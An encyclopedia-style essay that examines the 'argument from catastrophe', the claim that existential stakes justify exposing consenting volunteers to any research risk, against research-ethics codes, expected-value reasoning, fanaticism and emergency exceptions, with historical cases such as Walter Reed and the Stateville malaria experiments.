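# Existential stakes as a justification for dangerous research on consenting people

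## The argument and the rules it challenges

According to the argument from catastrophe, averting a catastrophe can justify exposing consenting research volunteers to any level of risk. Its defenders usually appeal to existential stakes, meaning the possible loss of humanity or of its long-term future. Related reasoning appears in debates about challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a pathogen, and in proposals to raise human intelligence by gene editing or brain implants as a protection against dangerous AI. The argument conflicts with the codes that researchers have worked under since the 1940s, but less than one might expect, because those codes already allow more risk in more important studies.

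A discussion that began in January 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, contains a very bare statement of the reasoning. A user had shared a talk by the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) had posted as *Genetically Enhance Humanity or Face Extinction* (2009). Savulescu argued that human altruism, cooperation and foresight are too limited for modern society, and that to avoid destroying themselves people must alter their political institutions, severely restrain their technology or change their own nature. The discussion moved on to emulations, which are computer simulations of whole human brains, and to editing their mental states and watching the results. Someone objected that this would be virtual brain surgery on conscious beings. The user who had started the discussion answered that volunteers could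 hopefully be found, but that in any case the survival of the world was at stake and "the end justifies the means".

The immediate subject was emulations, not genetic enhancement, but the reasoning applies to any dangerous experiment. At least one participant offered to volunteer. The words "in any case" matter because they make volunteers optional. The argument from catastrophe is more modest because it still requires volunteers. Much of its appeal comes from them, since a person who knowingly takes a risk to save everyone else seems more like a firefighter than a victim.

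### Research, risk and consent

*The Belmont Report* (1979), written by a US national commission on research with human subjects, distinguishes treatment from research by purpose. Treatment aims solely at an individual's well-being and has a reasonable expectation of success, while research aims to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge. Most of the people who benefit from that knowledge are not in the study. A surgeon who tries an unusual operation on one patient is not doing research just because the operation is new, although the commission wanted radical innovations to be formally studied early.

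This difference explains why researchers need a special justification for risk. Net risk is the part of a study's risk that expected benefit to the participant does not offset. A dangerous experimental cancer drug may carry little net risk if it gives a dying patient a fair chance of living longer. A first dose of an untested drug in a healthy volunteer is almost all net risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes less obvious cases. In a trial that compares a cheap drug with a somewhat better expensive one, the people who get the cheap drug bear a net risk because they could have had the better one. A biopsy done only for laboratory purposes carries net risk even in a trial that benefits its participants overall, because the researchers could have offered the treatment without it.

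The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether research on enhancement, which would make healthy people better than normal, counts as clinical research. The idea of net risk applies either way. A healthy volunteer has no illness for an implant or a gene edit to cure, so any benefit to offset the risk would have to come from the enhancement itself, and in an early study nobody knows whether there will be any.

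The risk to participants is weighed against a study's social value, which is the expected benefit of its results to other people. A single study seldom settles a question, so its results usually have to be combined with those of other studies. Then regulators have to approve a treatment, a company has to make it and patients have to be able to afford it. James Lind's scurvy experiment of 1747 illustrates both risk and social value. Lind, a ship's surgeon, divided twelve sick sailors into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. One pair drank sea water, which Lind strongly believed was a bad idea, and bore the risk immediately. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered within a week, but the Royal Navy took another fifty years to adopt citrus rations, which delayed the benefit to other sailors.

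Valid consent is informed, voluntary agreement from a person with decision-making capacity. Capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a particular choice. The Belmont commission suggested that a research volunteer may need more information than a patient, because the volunteer takes on risk unnecessary for their care. Researchers must also check that the person has understood, and this obligation grows with the seriousness of the risk. In some cases, a written or oral test may be suitable. Agreement is not voluntary if someone obtains it by threat (coercion) or by an excessive or improper reward (undue influence). An ordinary payment can become undue influence when the person is especially vulnerable.

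A review committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve a study on people before it starts. Its members consider whether the study needs human participants, how probable and severe the possible harms are, and whether the likely benefits justify them. Researchers may ask people to take part only after the committee approves the study, so volunteers' consent alone is not enough for it to go ahead.

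### What the codes require

American judges set out *The Nuremberg Code* in 1947, at the end of the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners. Three of its ten principles bear on the argument. Under principle 1, the participant's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential", and everyone who initiates, directs or engages in the experiment has a personal duty to check the quality of that consent. Under principle 5, researchers should not conduct an experiment if they have prior reason to believe it will cause death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," where the experimenting physicians also serve as subjects. Principle 6 ties the acceptable risk to the humanitarian importance of the problem.

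A defender of the argument from catastrophe can accept principle 6. If the permissible risk rises with the importance of the problem, it would seem to be very high when the problem is human extinction. Principle 5 is the obstacle because it has no exception for importance, though how much it rules out is unclear. It concerns a belief that death "will" occur, which on a narrow reading covers only experiments that are nearly certain to kill or disable. But suppose that 500 volunteers each face an independent 1% risk of death. Each of them will probably survive, while the chance that at least one dies is above 99%. The principle does not specify whether researchers should consider the individual or the group when judging whether death will occur.

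The other central code is the World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), which the association most recently amended in October 2024. Researchers may proceed only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to participants, and they must take measures to minimise both. The search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. The association added that these principles remain essential during public health emergencies. Researchers are responsible for protecting participants even when the participants have consented.

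The Declaration also requires the review committee to be independent enough to resist undue influence from researchers and sponsors, and to include at least one member of the general public. The committee may monitor an ongoing study, suspend it, or withdraw approval.

The principle that the participant takes priority over science is hard to interpret. Różyńska (2021), in *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously*, found versions of it in Council of Europe treaties, EU law on clinical trials and the international guideline on good clinical practice. Taken literally, it would seem to forbid every study with net risk, because such studies risk harming one person for the sake of others, yet current international standards permit them. Gert Helgesson and Stefan Eriksson had earlier concluded that the principle is "a vacuous figure of speech" and recommended deleting it.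 Różyńska disagrees, and reads it partly as a guide to interpreting the rest of each code, partly as a rule of procedure, and partly as a substantive bar on treating participants as instruments or exposing them to unacceptable risks. The argument from catastrophe conflicts with this last part, because its defenders can say that a willing volunteer is not a mere instrument but cannot accept that some risks are unacceptable whatever the stakes.

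In practice, the rules limit risk mainly by requiring that risks be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and that researchers reduce them to what the study needs. US federal regulations contain both requirements. Neither sets a numerical limit, and the main codes set no maximum probability of death or injury for consenting adults. The Belmont commission warned that committees would only rarely be able to weigh a study by quantitative methods. It did rule out brutal or inhumane treatment under all circumstances, but this restricts the kind of treatment, not the size of the risk.

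The limits are much stricter for people who cannot consent. Under the current Declaration, researchers may include them only if the study is likely to benefit them or carries no more than minimal risk and minimal burden, and a legal representative must agree. Różyńska points out that the Declaration did not permit non-therapeutic research on them until 2000. Finding that a volunteer lacks decision-making capacity can therefore reduce the permissible net risk from an open-ended amount to almost none.

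### The five premises

The argument from catastrophe can now have a more exact form:

1. A catastrophe threatens.
2. This study would appreciably lower its probability.
3. No safer route would do as well in time.
4. The volunteers give valid consent.
5. Valid consent plus sufficient expected benefit makes any risk permissible.

The conclusion is that researchers may run the study, however dangerous it is for the volunteers. Premises 1 to 3 are empirical claims about the threat, the study and its alternatives, and are meant to show that the expected benefit is sufficient. Premise 4 concerns particular people. Premise 5 is a moral principle, and someone could accept the other premises and still reject it.

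The argument needs all five. Without the threat, the study has only the social value of ordinary research, which nobody thinks can justify unlimited risk. The study must also help reduce the threat, and some proposals might increase it instead. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson have themselves worried that cognitive enhancement could speed up science and so increase the danger from weapons of mass destruction. If they are right, a volunteer in an enhancement experiment might risk death for research that makes a catastrophe more likely.

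Premise 3 fails if a safer design would yield the same knowledge soon enough, because the additional danger would then be unnecessary. *The Nuremberg Code* already has this rule in principle 2, under which an experiment should yield results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". Because the premise includes the words "in time", urgency can rule out a slow alternative such as years of animal work, but the dangerous study may be too slow as well. The user who shared Savulescu's talk in 2010 thought that genetic enhancement would have room to make a difference if AI far beyond human ability did not arrive until after 2060. Most of the people that user had asked at an AI research institute saw a very significant chance that it would come sooner.

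Premise 4 requires more than willingness, because a person who misunderstood the danger or agreed under threat has not accepted it. This requirement is hard to meet in experiments without precedent, where nobody can give the volunteers a reliable estimate of the risk. Consent is probably still possible, since the Belmont commission had in mind volunteers who know that a procedure is perhaps not fully understood and can decide on that basis. But researchers cannot present a guess as a known probability.

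Premise 5 departs furthest from established research ethics. In a paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, discussed in the commentary *Ethics and Clinical Research* (2000), Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue that informed consent is usually necessary but never sufficient. They also require social value, scientific validity, fair selection of participants, a favourable balance of risks and benefits, independent review and respect for the people who enrol. Premise 5 requires a large benefit as well as consent, so a defender could accept most of their list. The disagreement is about whether a large enough benefit can outweigh any level of risk.

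The claim that consent and great social value make *more* risk permissible than usual is too weak to support the defender's conclusion that they make *any* risk permissible when the stakes are existential. The codes already leave room for the weaker claim. The Belmont commission accepted that the interests of others may sometimes be enough by themselves to justify the risks of a study, provided that researchers protect the participants' rights. For studies with a significant risk of serious impairment, it wanted committees to be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification, but it allowed that in rare cases the justification might lie in the "manifest voluntariness" of taking part. If the weaker claim is true, the permissible risk may be high when the stakes are existential, but someone still has to determine how high. To reach the stronger conclusion, a defender must deny that there is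 a level of net risk that no social value could justify, even with consent.

### Two claims that are not part of the argument

Some people hold that, with enough at stake, researchers may use others without their consent. The LessWrong comment implies this. Savulescu and Persson's own remedy for catastrophe, moral enhancement by drugs or genetic engineering, is a similar case if a government makes it compulsory. It would then be a policy for a whole population, not an experiment, but the size of the danger would again be the justification for acting without people's consent. Someone who thinks high stakes can override consent can keep premises 1 to 3 and does not need premise 4.

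Critics may suspect that the argument from catastrophe would also justify research on people who have not consented. If the stakes outweigh any amount of harm to a volunteer, they may seem to outweigh the lack of consent too. The best reply is probably that consent removes a complaint the volunteer would otherwise have against the researcher, while the stakes provide the reason for running the study. Without consent, the complaint remains, however much others would benefit. This reply gives defenders a principled reason to limit the research to volunteers, but they must then show that consent can remove the complaint at every level of risk, including near-certain death.

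The other claim is that people have a duty to volunteer. The five premises do not imply this duty. Many acts are permissible without being obligatory. For example, a person may give a kidney to a stranger but does no wrong by keeping it. Belief in a duty to volunteer could also make valid consent harder to obtain. The Belmont commission said that unjustifiable pressure usually occurs when people with authority or commanding influence urge someone to take part, especially where sanctions are possible. An official who tells candidates that humanity's survival depends on them, and that refusing would be wrong, comes close to exerting this kind of pressure.

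## From the size of the stakes to the value of one study

The size of a possible catastrophe does not by itself make any particular study valuable. A large asteroid could end human life, but that does not add to the importance of an asthma drug trial, or of an asteroid study whose results nobody could act on. Establishing premises 1 to 3 therefore takes more than a terrible threat. The expected loss must also be lower if researchers run the dangerous study than if they take the best safer course.

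### What a study adds

The expected value of a study is the product of five factors:

*expected value = probability of the catastrophe × probability that the study succeeds × probability that its result is used in time × share of the risk this removes × size of the loss*

The share is relative, so a result that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% removes a tenth of the risk. Premise 1 concerns the first and last factors, and premise 2 concerns the middle three. Testing premise 3 means calculating the same product for the best safer alternative and subtracting it from the original product.

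Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance this century of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people now alive. A dangerous study has a 10% chance of success. If it succeeds, there is a 10% chance that anyone uses the result in time, and using it would remove 0.1% of the risk. The study then lowers the probability of the catastrophe by one in ten million, which is worth 800 expected lives. A safer study would give the same answer but take longer, so the chance of timely use is only 5% and its expected value is 400 lives. The dangerous study's advantage is 400 lives, but it also exposes 100 volunteers to a 50% risk of death each. Subtracting those 50 expected deaths reduces the advantage to 350 lives. This calculation assumes that a death researchers cause is no worse than a death they fail to prevent, which favors the dangerous study.

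The table shows how many lives ahead or behind the dangerous study would be if one factor changed tenfold. The chances of success and of timely use change only for the dangerous study, the other three for both.

| Factor changed | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the catastrophe | 10 behind | 3,950 ahead |
| Probability that the study succeeds | 370 behind | 7,550 ahead |
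| Probability of use in time | 370 behind | 7,550 ahead |
| Share of the risk removed | 10 behind | 3,950 ahead |
| Size of the loss | 10 behind | 3,950 ahead |

A tenfold overestimate of any single factor would reverse the verdict, and an error of that size would not be surprising for an unprecedented threat. Smaller errors also multiply, so someone who doubles each of the five factors overstates the study's value 32 times. Arguments from existential stakes emphasise the size of the loss, but it affects the result no more than the other factors do. If the chance of success is ten times lower, the safer study is better even if the dangerous one harms nobody. If the two studies are equally good, the difference in their value is zero, however large the catastrophe.

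The same comparison applies to the number of volunteers. *The Challenge for Coronavirus Vaccine Testing* (Steuwer, 2024) defends challenge trials with young, healthy people but argues that each additional participant must be justified by the marginal benefit, meaning the benefit researchers could not get without that participant. If 60 volunteers would answer the question as well as 100, the other 40 in the example face a 50% risk of death without adding any benefit.

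The share of the risk removed can also be negative. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) discusses technologies that might rescue humanity from one danger but expose it to a worse one. One example is a plan to cool the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within about five or ten years, so if a war or pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would shoot up while people were already struggling with that disaster. Baum thinks this could end in extinction. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how bad global warming would be without the particles.

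To allow for such cases, the formula needs the expected share of the risk that the study removes, with harmful outcomes included. Suppose that a result has a 90% chance of removing 0.1% of the risk and a 10% chance of adding 1% to it. On average, it increases the risk by 0.01%. A defender cannot justify this study by pointing to the size of the catastrophe, because a larger catastrophe makes the expected harm larger.

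### From a result to its use

The probability of timely use is easy to forget because it depends on people outside the study. Evans (2020) made it the central issue for COVID-19 challenge trials in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*. By July 2020 the disease had killed more than 500,000 people, and supporters of the trials hoped to save many lives by getting a vaccine sooner. Evans, a philosopher, did not object to challenge trials in principle. He argued that because "vaccines are not vaccinations", the trials have social value only if there is some expectation that the benefit will be delivered.

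He gave specific reasons for his doubt. The international alliances for developing and distributing vaccines might not be equipped for a campaign of this size, and the United States was planning to leave the World Health Organization. Britain and the United States had both claimed priority access to a vaccine. US law allows a funding agency to widen the licensing of publicly funded inventions, but no agency had used this power in 40 years. In one poll, a third of Americans said they would not try to get vaccinated.

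These obstacles reduce the expected benefit, but perhaps by less than Evans implies. If a third of people refuse a vaccine, two thirds may still take it, and even an unfair distribution saves lives. Evans does not say how much confidence in delivery would be enough. The objection is more serious when there are more steps between the experiment and the protection. If researchers raised a volunteer's intelligence, for example, the volunteer would still have to choose useful work, succeed at it and persuade other people to act on it.

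Evans also noticed that the design of a study can affect whether people use its result. Some conspiracy theories already held that vaccine researchers deliberately harm people, and real abuses in the history of medicine made them easier to believe. A trial that infected volunteers on purpose might strengthen these theories and make fewer people willing to be vaccinated, so it could do less good than a safer study even if it produced an answer sooner.

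He proposed securing distribution before infecting anyone. Governments and funders would commit money and agree on access to the vaccine, and they would consult communities early. A defender of the argument from catastrophe has good reason to accept this condition, because it raises the expected value of the study without adding risk for the volunteers.

Evans also cites a case in which a safer alternative counted heavily. In December 2016, reviewers considered a challenge trial for the Zika virus. They had no strong argument that it would speed up a vaccine, and no indication that ordinary field trials would be prohibitively difficult. Both points counted against the trial, even though Zika was a public health emergency.

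### Known risks and speculative benefits

Some people would avoid these calculations by setting a fixed ceiling on research risk. Miller and Joffe (2009), in *Limits to research risks*, looked for a principled ceiling for consenting adults and concluded that there is none. They could not see a non-arbitrary way to set a maximum probability of death that applied however valuable the knowledge was. This seems to help the argument from catastrophe. But they also urged caution about serious risks, because researchers usually know much more about a study's risks than about its benefits.

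Miller and Joffe's main comparison is with living organ donors. A healthy person who gives up a kidney or part of a lung or liver has roughly a 0.03% to 0.5% chance of dying in the operation, and doctors accept this risk to help the recipient. Now suppose surgeons removed the same organs from healthy volunteers to study how to preserve organs outside the body, and then threw them away. The volunteers would face the same risks, and the knowledge might eventually help many more people than one transplant does. Miller and Joffe still expect a review committee to hesitate, and think it should, because a transplant is very likely to help a particular patient, while the experiment has an unknown chance of producing knowledge that might improve future transplants.

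In the formula, the probabilities of success and timely use are close to 1 for a transplant, while for a single experiment both may be small, and nobody knows how small. In *Should IRB role include risk-benefit analysis?* (2009), Miller told an interviewer that science as a system does great good over time, but that any one study contributes little to it. The public policy researcher Barry Bozeman added that analysing a study's design may show that its apparent benefits don't exist, and that committees lack the expertise for such analysis.

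Committees may also judge benefits more optimistically than risks. According to *Balancing uncertain risks and benefits in human subjects research* (2009), they apply a version of the precautionary principle to risks, but judge scientific merit by a tacit "sanguinity principle" that treats uncertainty as inevitable. This habit probably does little harm when the risk comes from a blood test, but it is more worrying when an applicant supports a near-lethal experiment with a very large estimate of its benefit.

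But uncertainty justifies caution only while it lasts. Miller and Joffe allow considerably higher risks in a public health emergency if large populations could benefit quickly. They discuss Walter Reed's experiments in Cuba around 1900, when yellow fever killed an estimated 10–60% of the people who caught it. Reed's team exposed 33 volunteers, including some of its own members, to mosquitoes that might carry the disease, or injected them with patients' blood. Several fell ill, and one of the researchers died. Miller and Joffe think that similar risks might be acceptable today in an emergency. The study had a precise question, and health authorities would learn from the answer what they had to fight. Few proposals to prevent human extinction are as clear about what would count as success or who would use the result.

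### A tiny chance of an enormous benefit

If we multiply a study's chance of working by the loss it could prevent, a large enough loss can make the study's expected value exceed any harm to the volunteers, however small the chance. Letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh any certain or likely harm is called fanaticism. Steuwer gives the example of researchers who believe that an experiment on a live lung, removed from a patient, might end a pandemic immediately. They admit that the chance is extremely small and that the patient will almost certainly die.

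Suppose the chance of success is one in a million and success would save 10 million people. Each experiment would then save ten lives in expectation and kill one volunteer. If researchers repeated it until it worked, they would kill a million volunteers on average before saving the 10 million. Someone who judges by expected value alone has to approve of the whole series, provided the volunteers are willing and there is no safer route.

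Steuwer thinks it would be wrong to do the experiment even once, and concludes that high risks to a participant are excessive when the chance of benefit is small. In support, he imagines someone willing to run into a burning skyscraper, facing almost certain death, for a small chance of putting out the fire and saving everyone inside. He argues that even if it would be wrong to stop this person, it does not follow that others may provide the means to do it, and researchers who run a lethal experiment are providing the means.

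He does not make entirely clear which feature of these cases he objects to. In the lung case he stresses the small chance of benefit, but in the fire he stresses the rescuer's small chance of survival. If the lung experiment had a 50% chance of ending the pandemic, the objection about benefit would disappear, but the objection about survival would remain. He also does not say how small a chance is too small.

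Any answer to that last question has to address a surprisingly strong body of philosophical work. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that for any probability above zero, however tiny, and any finite value that one could have for certain, some larger finite value is great enough to make the gamble better. In the opening example, a donor can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson's own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he does not trust it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000.

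*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how reasonable-looking steps can lead to the long shot. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below 1 in 10²¹, and will almost certainly die that night.

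There are three possible responses, none of them attractive. The first is to accept a reckless theory, on which one should take the final ticket. The second is to accept a timid theory, on which at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The third is to deny that a series of improvements must end with something better than it started with. Beckstead and Thomas set out serious problems for both recklessness and timidity. Someone could construct a similar series of experiments that ends with the lung experiment, where each is slightly less likely to work than the one before but would be vastly more valuable if it did. Anyone who approves of the first experiment and rejects the last has to explain where the series goes wrong.

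Wilkinson's strangest argument concerns the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation. Suppose that someone rejects fanaticism, judges options by the total value in all of history, and does not know how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, which no present choice can affect. Wilkinson shows that, with the right kind of uncertainty, a long shot can be at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. The person must then prefer the long shot, even though they know they would stop thinking it better if archaeologists discovered the truth, whatever it was. Tarsney (2024), in *Against anti‐fanaticism*, likewise argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism without giving up one of three very plausible principles.

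These arguments are hard to dismiss, but they do not show that researchers may perform the lung experiment. They concern which gamble is better, and an option can be better without being permissible. Most people would say that five deaths are worse than one, but also that a surgeon may not kill one patient to provide organs for five others. Beckstead and Thomas are not committed to the view that people ought always to choose the best prospect. Steuwer can therefore agree that the lung experiment has a high expected value and still reject it, as long as his reason concerns what researchers may do to a person, as his three standards for acceptable research risk do. But the volunteer in the lung experiment consents, unlike the surgeon's patient, so Steuwer has to explain why consent is not enough.

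If a high expected value is always a sufficient benefit, premise 5 permits the lung experiment whenever the patient agrees. A defender of the argument from catastrophe who finds this unacceptable can require a minimum chance of success, but must then say what that minimum is.

### If future generations count

Most defenders of the argument count everyone who might live later as well as the 8 billion people now alive, because extinction would also prevent those future lives. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critical chapter on the study of existential risk, reports a low estimate by Jason Matheney of 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) future people if humanity never leaves Earth. Using this number in the invented example increases the dangerous study's advantage from 400 lives to 500 million, which makes its 50 expected deaths negligible. To balance those deaths, the study would only have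 to reduce the probability of extinction by five in a quadrillion.

One could then argue that nearly any study with some connection to extinction is better than doing nothing, but it would not necessarily be better than the alternatives. If two studies aim to prevent the same extinction, the number of future people at stake is the same for both, so their ranking depends on which one reduces the probability of extinction more. Counting future generations may give society a good reason to spend much more on preventing extinction, but it does not give a committee a reason to choose the dangerous study over the safer one.

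Counting future people also magnifies every harmful side effect. Miller and Joffe point out that deaths in research can damage public trust, citing the strong reactions to the deaths of Jesse Gelsinger in a gene transfer trial and Ellen Roche in an asthma experiment. If the 50 deaths in the example caused a scandal, governments might restrict research that would have made humanity safer. If this raised the probability of extinction by one in ten million, the expected loss would be a billion lives, twice the advantage of the study. Nobody can estimate such effects to one part in ten million, so the study's overall expected effect could easily be positive or negative.

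Critics worry most that the volunteers hardly matter in the calculation, since its result is practically the same whether 50 of them die or 5,000. Anyone who counts future generations this way and still wants to protect volunteers needs a limit that does not come from the calculation.

One could also deny that the loss is so large. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent people from being born. On such a view, the number of lives at stake is closer to 8 billion. The dangerous study in the example would still come out ahead, so the argument from catastrophe does not depend on counting future people. But increasing the stakes can make up for almost any weakness in a study only if we count future people.

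### How far to trust the estimates

Cremer and Kemp object to the probabilities as well as the values. They argue that existential risk researchers rely on expected value where it is least reliable, under deep uncertainty and with little information about probabilities. Their best-known target is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. AI contributes the most to that estimate, and Ord's figure for it draws on a survey of machine-learning researchers, which Cremer and Kemp doubt can settle the matter. A precise-looking number also seems scientifically credible and can hide personal judgements about what would count as a loss. Cremer and Kemp propose a plausibility threshold so that highly improbable dangers do not take up attention and money.

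The usual reply is that some of these dangers are not improbable. Cremer and Kemp anticipate this reply and object that it only avoids the general problem, but it is quite a good defence of premise 1. They themselves list estimates of one in six, more than one in four and one in two for this century, although the last covers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Even if all of them were ten times too high, the danger would still be above 1%. Refusing to estimate does not help either, because a committee that approves or rejects a study is acting on some view of its benefits, even if nobody writes down a number.

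The reply is much weaker for premise 2. A one in six chance of catastrophe is no evidence that a particular experiment would change that chance. A defender of the experiment can avoid fanaticism about the threat and still rely on a tiny chance that the experiment makes a difference.

Small contributions can add up. If each of a thousand studies lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million, together they lower it by about one in a thousand. A committee that rejected any study with an effect smaller than one in 100,000 would reject them all and lose the whole benefit. It would do better to ask first whether the research programme is likely to work, and then what the study adds to it. Reed's experiments would probably have passed this test, but the lung experiment would fail because it belongs to no programme that anyone expects to succeed. The first dangerous trial in a new field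 is harder to judge, because there are no earlier results to help answer either question.

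## Whether an emergency suspends the ordinary rules

A researcher can appeal to a catastrophe in two ways to justify a dangerous study. One is to accept the ordinary rules and argue that they allow more risk than usual because the study is so valuable. The other is to say that some of the rules do not apply during an emergency. In a pandemic, for instance, one team might ask a review committee to accept a 1% risk of death, while another infects its volunteers without review because there is no time. Both teams have to show that their study is worth the risk, but the second also has to explain why the emergency frees it from review.

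Some departures from normal practice use an exception already in the rules, so they don't suspend the rules. *Emergency Preservation and Resuscitation Trial* defends a study of patients who had little chance of survival and could not be asked for consent. The study was exempt from the US federal standards for informed consent. Such an exemption requires, among other conditions, that the patient's life be in danger and that the study offer that patient a prospect of benefit. Regulators set these limits in advance, whereas someone who suspends a rule during a crisis has to devise the limits as well.

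The argument from catastrophe still requires consent, which would be hard to suspend legally anyway. *Back to WHAT?* (Solbakk, Bentzen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding UN treaty of 1966, forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone without free consent, and that states may not suspend this ban even in a public emergency. The drafters considered allowing compulsory measures "in the interest of community health" but rejected the idea because it might lead to abuse. If an emergency suspends any rules, they must therefore be others, such as independent review, the duty to minimise risk, or the Nuremberg bar on experiments that researchers expect to kill or disable.

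### What a society can afford

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic account of an emergency exception in "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects" (1969). He argued that society can usually forgo life-saving research, in reply to people who said it "cannot afford" to. In passages that appear in the Washington Examiner's *Stem Cells and Torture* (2009), he writes that society can go on flourishing while diseases kill at their normal rate, and that medical progress is "an optional goal". This is hard on patients who will die before anyone finds a cure, but Jonas thought that a habit of using people for the sake of progress might endanger society in a way that slower progress would not.

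Jonas made an exception for calamities that a society cannot tolerate, such as the Black Death or, perhaps, the chronic ravages of malaria. These might call for "extraordinary remedies, including, perhaps, the invasion of private sacrosanctities". He likened such a catastrophe to a state of war, and held that what people do then cannot serve as a precedent for normal times. Leon Kass, chairman of the President's Council on Bioethics, summarised the idea in the council's discussion of Jonas's essay, transcribed in *Toward a "Richer Bioethics"* (2002). He said that averting a disaster is different from promoting a good, and that most medical research is closer to promoting a good.

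Existential stakes seem to meet this condition easily, since no society survives human extinction. Jonas's exception goes further than the argument from catastrophe in one respect. That argument requires volunteers, whereas the Examiner essay takes Jonas to mean that a society facing an acute epidemic might have to conscript research subjects. But Jonas distinguished experiments from war service. On Kass's reading, a conscripted soldier still acts and understands the action, while an experimental subject becomes a thing that others act upon. A country's right to order soldiers into battle therefore does not automatically entitle it to infect them with plague.

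The exception also affects whether anyone has a duty to volunteer. *Beyond voluntary consent* (Fethe, 1993) defends Jonas's claim that people have no moral or social obligation to take part in medical experiments except in widespread medical emergencies, though it rejects his advice to look first for volunteers who identify with the project. This leaves open whether people have such an obligation in an emergency. If they do, refusing will be hardest when researchers ask for the greatest sacrifices.

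The rule about precedents is attractive but difficult to apply. Once a committee has approved one near-lethal study, the next applicant will cite it. Jonas could answer that each applicant must prove a separate emergency, which works as long as emergencies are rare and end. But many people who worry about human extinction expect the danger to last for decades. An exception lasting that long would be the normal rule for researchers working during it.

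### Dangers that have not arrived

Jonas had in mind epidemics in which people were already dying, but many existential dangers are only forecasts, some of them for half a century ahead. He wrote that a society has to take responsibility for its future, so averting disaster includes long-term prevention, but because the need is less urgent, it justifies less sweeping measures. On this view, a forecast can justify some extra risk without suspending the rules, and the amount depends on how urgent the threat is.

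The political philosopher Michael Walzer set a stricter test for what he called a "supreme emergency" in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The danger must be imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". His main example is Britain in 1940, which had few other means of fighting Nazi Germany and began to bomb German cities, breaking the rule against deliberately attacking civilians. Walzer hesitantly defends the early bombing. He also thinks that most of the civilian deaths came from bombing that continued after the emergency had passed.

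Human extinction is clearly extreme enough. Walzer describes the loss of a community as greater than any we can imagine, "except for the destruction of humanity itself". His two conditions do not require an enemy, so an asteroid or a virus could satisfy them. However, a danger that is decades away is not imminent. This matters in practice because people with more time can usually find safer options, and because a long-range forecast is more likely to be wrong.

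But whether a situation is an emergency may depend on when the last chance to prevent the harm comes, rather than on when the harm comes. Suppose that an asteroid will strike in thirty years and that only a spacecraft launched next year could deflect it. It would be odd to deny that this is an emergency. A researcher could say the same about an experiment that must start now to be of use in thirty years. That claim needs separate evidence, because showing that a catastrophe is likely by 2060 does not show that a particular experiment must start this year.

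People may also disagree about whether a danger exists. Somebody has to declare the emergency, and those most eager to declare it may be the people who want to run the study. Brian Orend, another theorist of war, proposes five rules for a country in a supreme emergency: use extreme measures only as a last resort, declare them publicly, appeal for international help, aim only at survival, and have a reasonable probability of success. The rule about publicity is especially useful for research, because a team that must announce its reasons gives experts who doubt the danger a chance to answer.

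Walzer thinks the moral prohibition on extreme measures remains in force even when leaders must override it, and that overriding it "leaves guilt behind". For Orend, a supreme emergency is a tragedy in which every available option is wrong. Defenders of the argument from catastrophe draw the more comfortable conclusion that researchers may run the dangerous study. They could reply that a volunteer, unlike a bombed civilian, has consented. That reply is fair, but it makes consent the justification, and it is then unclear what the emergency adds beyond a very large expected benefit.

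### Prisoners and malaria

Researchers have deliberately infected people since at least 1796, when Edward Jenner inoculated the nine-year-old James Phipps against smallpox and then exposed him to the disease. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, finds that the usual argument for such studies has been that they benefit huge numbers of other people. Rosenheck also argues that judgements of risk and benefit always depend on the institution that makes them and on its interests, as well as on the evidence. In 2020, different institutions weighed the COVID-19 trials differently. Governments at war have a particularly strong interest in judging that the benefit is large.

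During the Second World War, malaria disabled many American troops in the Pacific, and Japan had captured the main source of quinine, the standard drug. US researchers infected over 400 prisoners to test new treatments, according to *Respect for bioethical principles and human rights in prisons*. The best-known study began in 1944 at Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois, where prisoners signed consent forms and received payment, and some could hope for an earlier release. Defence lawyers at the Nuremberg doctors' trial cited the American prison research. A committee appointed by the governor of Illinois later found the Stateville experiments ethically acceptable, but its chairman, the physiologist Andrew Ivy, had testified for the prosecution at Nuremberg and had an obvious reason to distinguish the American studies from the German ones.

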